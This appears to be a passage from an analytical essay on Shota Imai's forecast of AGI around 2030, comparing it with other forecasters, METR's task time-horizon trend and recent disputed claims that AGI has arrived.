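The two Imais largely agreed that finding problems was work for people. Most of the mathematical evidence fits that view, because people posed the famous problems that AI has solved. Many of the lesser-known problems it has solved come from a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects Paul Erdős's problems. Erdős sometimes stated them ambiguously, and Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each.

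But there is some evidence that even a weak system from 2024 could occasionally find a question worth asking, although it could not reliably tell such questions from old ones. One of The AI Scientist's papers tried to explain grokking, in which a neural network suddenly starts to generalize long after memorizing its training data, by measuring how far the network could be compressed. Lu and colleagues thought the idea particularly interesting but the execution poor. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), apparently referring to this paper, notes that human researchers published a deeper and better-executed study of effectively the same idea months later.

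Shota Imai may have changed his view on this. In June 2025, he listed Nobel-class research, from planning the project to writing the paper, among the things AI agents would become able to do. Planning such research would seem to require finding the problem first.

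## When does he expect AGI?

Imai expects AGI around 2030. He gave the date on 20 February 2026, in slides for a working group on foreign-language teaching at the education ministry, MEXT. He wrote that AGI equal to people in all intellectual abilities is highly likely to appear around then if the current technical approach continues.

Three weeks later he spoke at a symposium on rural Japan, and the agriculture ministry's flyer lists him as a speaker. The ministry published a set of slides titled *農山漁村 x AIに関わる 2026年のAI研究重要トピック* (2026) ("Key Topics in 2026 AI Research for Farming, Mountain and Fishing Villages"). The slides don't name an author, but one describes a trend that "Imai" predicts. The prediction is that AGI may appear around 2030, which is the same date in slightly weaker wording. The weaker wording is little evidence that his view had changed, since he writes his slides in a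 kind of shorthand.

Neither presentation includes a calculation for the 2030 date. Imai argues from the scaling law that adding resources might be enough to reach AGI. That is a reason to expect AGI eventually, but to get a date he would also need to know how much scale AGI takes and how fast companies will pay for it. So 2030 is probably a judgement, informed by forecasts from better-known people, which he had been showing audiences since at least June 2025.

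### Other people's dates

In the June 2025 lecture, Imai gave no AGI date of his own. He showed these six forecasts instead:

| Forecaster | Forecast on Imai's slide |
|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, University of Toronto | 5 to 20 years |
| Yann LeCun, then at Meta | A few years to 10 years, and today's language models may not be enough |
| Yoshua Bengio, University of Montreal | "Just a few years" to 10 years |
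| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Superintelligence in about 2030 or 2031 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The next few years, probably within 10 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2026 at the earliest |

(The slide labels the Montreal professor as LeCun too, evidently by mistake. Imai had corrected this by February 2026.)

This list is hard to read as a consensus. Altman's date is for superintelligence, which should be harder to build than AGI, and Amodei's is the earliest he thought possible. Hassabis's was out of date by the time Imai showed it. Hassabis had moved to "probably 3–5 years away" by January 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*

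The list also leans towards people who build AI, since four of the six worked for AI developers at the time. Someone who thought AGI was a century away would be less likely to start a company to build it. Barfield (2025) reported in *Startups and academics clash* that many researchers saw the AI companies' claims as marketing spin.

Imai anticipated some of this suspicion. He told the finance ministry that Amodei was more than a rich or famous executive, and called his views the sincere forecast of someone who had done research in physics, biology and medicine. But the forecast he was praising was about medicine, and he seems to have misread its timing. According to his slide, Amodei expects human lifespans to reach about 150 years within another five to ten years. In Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), the five to ten years begin only once powerful AI exists.

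### Why he thinks researchers forecast too late

Imai says AI researchers are almost always right about what will happen, but they almost always predict it will take longer than it does. He suggests treating a forecast of ten years as three. His main exception is humanlike movement in real robots.

He supports the rule with four examples:

- In 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT said that AI would need at least 20 years to understand the content of images. Imai says AI partly managed it in 2015, and that models such as GPT-4 now do it almost perfectly.
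- In 2020 Max Tegmark, also of MIT, listed some relatively safe careers, including teaching, nursing, law, art and massage. Imai says generative AI has since put more than half of them among the most affected occupations.
- In Imai's view, ChatGPT came about three years ahead of the forecast for language understanding by his teacher "M", evidently Yutaka Matsuo.
- Ray Kurzweil, a futurist whom Imai lists separately from the researchers, predicted that AI would pass the Turing test by 2029. Imai considers the test effectively passed in 2024.

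All four support the idea that AI arrives early, but they give much less support for shortening a ten-year forecast to three. Kurzweil made his prediction in 1999, so AI took 25 of the 30 years he allowed. GPT-4 came out nine years after Poggio's forecast, nearly half of his 20. Poggio looks wrong by more than Imai's rule would suggest only if the partial success of 2015 counts. Tegmark gave no date, and AI can affect a job a great deal without being able to do it.

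The larger problem is how Imai chose his examples. Once AI has beaten a forecast, it is clear that the forecast was too slow, but people can always say that an unmet forecast just hasn't come true yet. Forecasts that were too optimistic are also easy to find. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, which is roughly a forecast of AGI by 1985.

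Imai could reply that he was talking mostly about the period since deep learning took off in the early 2010s. That excludes Simon, but some more recent forecasting has also been too optimistic. Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project, said in 2015 that his team wanted to make sure his 11-year-old son would never need a driving licence, which gave them about four and a half years. Driverless taxis now operate in several cities, but most teenagers who want to get around by car still have to learn to drive. Driving may, however, fall under Imai's exception for robots.

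In 2016 Hinton, who is first on Imai's list, said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. Hospitals still need radiologists. Hinton told *The New York Times* in May 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

So the rule is too strong to hold for AI forecasts in general. It seems much more plausible that forecasts made since about 2020 have tended to predict advances later than they happened, and recent progress in mathematics and software fits this well.

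It is unclear whether the rule also applies to Imai's own dates. At the finance ministry he asked his listeners to assume that everything he had described would happen clearly sooner, and on a larger scale, than he was telling them. In February 2026 the year 2030 was about four years away, and adjusting that the way he adjusts other researchers' forecasts would put AGI in the spring of 2027. But someone who believes their own forecasts are too late should make them earlier until they no longer believe that. The February slides repeat neither the rule nor the warning, so the 2030 date may already include the correction.

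### A month of work

Before 2026, the closest Imai came to an AGI timeline was a forecast about agents. He told the finance ministry that AI might be able to automate complex tasks that take a person a month of work by about 2028 to 2031. He took this forecast from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate.

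METR measured it like this:

1. Skilled people attempted tasks, mostly in software, and METR recorded how long they took. The tasks ranged from a few seconds to many hours.
2. AI agents attempted the same tasks, several times each.
3. For each model, METR fitted a curve relating its chance of success to the time a person needed.

With t for the human time and h for the model's time horizon, the curve is

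P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β says how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. A task with t equal to h gives a probability of one half, whatever β is. The best model in March 2025 had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019.

A working month is about 167 hours. Going from one hour to 167 takes about 7.4 doublings. At seven months each, that takes 52 months, which leads to mid-2029. METR gave a range from late 2028 to early 2031 because it was unsure of the trend, and Imai's years come from that range.

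By February 2026 he thought this estimate was wrong, because progress was speeding up considerably. METR's later measurements support him. Its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On the old trend, horizons would have reached only about seven hours by then. Reaching 167 hours would take 2.6 more doublings, or nine to ten months at the new pace, which points to about September 2027.

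This is a useful test of Imai's rule because METR published its forecast before anyone knew the outcome. AI is ahead of schedule, as he would expect. If AI does become able to do month-long tasks in September 2027, it will have taken 30 months instead of 52, which is like making ten years of predicted progress in about six. Making it in three would have meant reaching month-long tasks in mid-2026, and AI had not reached them by November.

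The two extrapolations aren't strictly comparable. METR's newer tasks are harder and have checkable answers, so a 27-hour horizon on them may not be equivalent to a 27-hour horizon on the 2025 tasks. Long tasks are also expensive to time, because it means paying skilled people to spend days on each one. The doubling time has just halved, and it could change again in either direction.

Even a reliable date for month-long tasks would not establish when AGI will arrive. A model with a one-month horizon fails half of the month-long tasks it attempts, and its horizon is much shorter if it has to succeed more often. The model that managed about an hour at a 50% success rate in 2025 managed only about 15 minutes at 80%. METR's human times also came largely from people new to the code they were working on. When METR compared such contractors with the software's maintainers, the contractors took 5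 to 18 times as long. An employee's month of work therefore probably contains much more than a month-long task in METR's sense, and it also involves colleagues, changing instructions and a lot of unwritten knowledge.

Imai has become less careful about this distinction. METR wrote in 2025 that AI might automate "many software tasks" that take people a month. Imai's June 2025 version dropped the word "software", and by February 2026 he was describing the forecast as the automation of *all* the work a person does in a month. That would be close to AGI, but METR had not predicted it.

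### Where 2030 stands among forecasts now

Imai's date was close to the one Hassabis held at the time. Hassabis's AlphaGo had helped draw Imai into AI by beating a Go champion. In May 2026 Hassabis still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but saw 2029 as possible, as Axios' *DeepMind CEO* reported. By October he expected it within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon'* (2026) in *The Free Press Journal*.

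DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg is even more optimistic. In November, he put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). A forecast of 2030 therefore now looks fairly cautious by the standards of AI company leaders, although Imai has had little time to revise it.

The forecasters disagree partly because they mean different things by AGI. Legg's minimal AGI is an agent that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. Hassabis wants the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has suggested testing whether an AI trained only on what was known in 1911 could come up with general relativity, which very few people could do.

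Others think AGI is already here. In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "For me personally, I do think we're there". Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society replied in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It added that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI, which makes the claims hard to prove or refute.

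The evidence the society collected is impressive but uneven. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, the kind of problem Imai had used in 2025 to show o3's progress. On ARC-AGI-3, where an AI has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments, it scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between steps. It usually needed fewer actions than a typical person. But it scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. The organization behind ARC-AGI-3 warns that even a perfect score on it would not prove AGI had arrived.

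AGI Society also argues against crediting one system with what several have done. An internal OpenAI model stronger than Astra produced the company's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and Astra formalized and checked it. The distinction matters because AGI must be general, and a company whose models can together do everything may not have a single model that can.

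If AGI is defined loosely enough, the dispute began much earlier. Jones, whom the Japanese banking group MUFG quotes on the subject, says that AGI in the literal sense arguably arrived with large language models, because they are artificial, show some intelligence, and are far more general than a chess program.

Imai came closer to defining AGI in his February 2026 slides for MEXT than in his earlier ones, but he described it in three ways: AI equal to or better than people, AI that can do everything people can do, and AI that equals people in all intellectual abilities. He attached his date to the third. It sounds stricter than Legg's standard, because "all" rules out an AI with a few serious weaknesses, but he doesn't say whether "people" means average people or the best in each field. In the same slides he put language models at or above doctorate level in knowledge and reasoning. He didn't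 say what was still missing, though he evidently thought something was, since he placed AGI four years away.

If AGI has to do everything people can do, it must also handle physical tasks. In February Imai described humanoid robots as good enough for practical use and in some respects better than people. He was more cautious in his March slides for 農林水産省, the agriculture ministry, where he warned against being fooled by acrobatic demonstrations because the real test is the small, dexterous movements people make every day without thinking. He also called talk of a "ChatGPT moment" for robots a clear exaggeration, though he expected the technical problems to be mostly solved within one to three years, with widespread use coming later. On that schedule, robots could be capable enough by 2029 for his date to hold even under his broadest definition of AGI. But this relies on a forecast about humanlike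 movement, the one area where he had said researchers' forecasts don't come true early.
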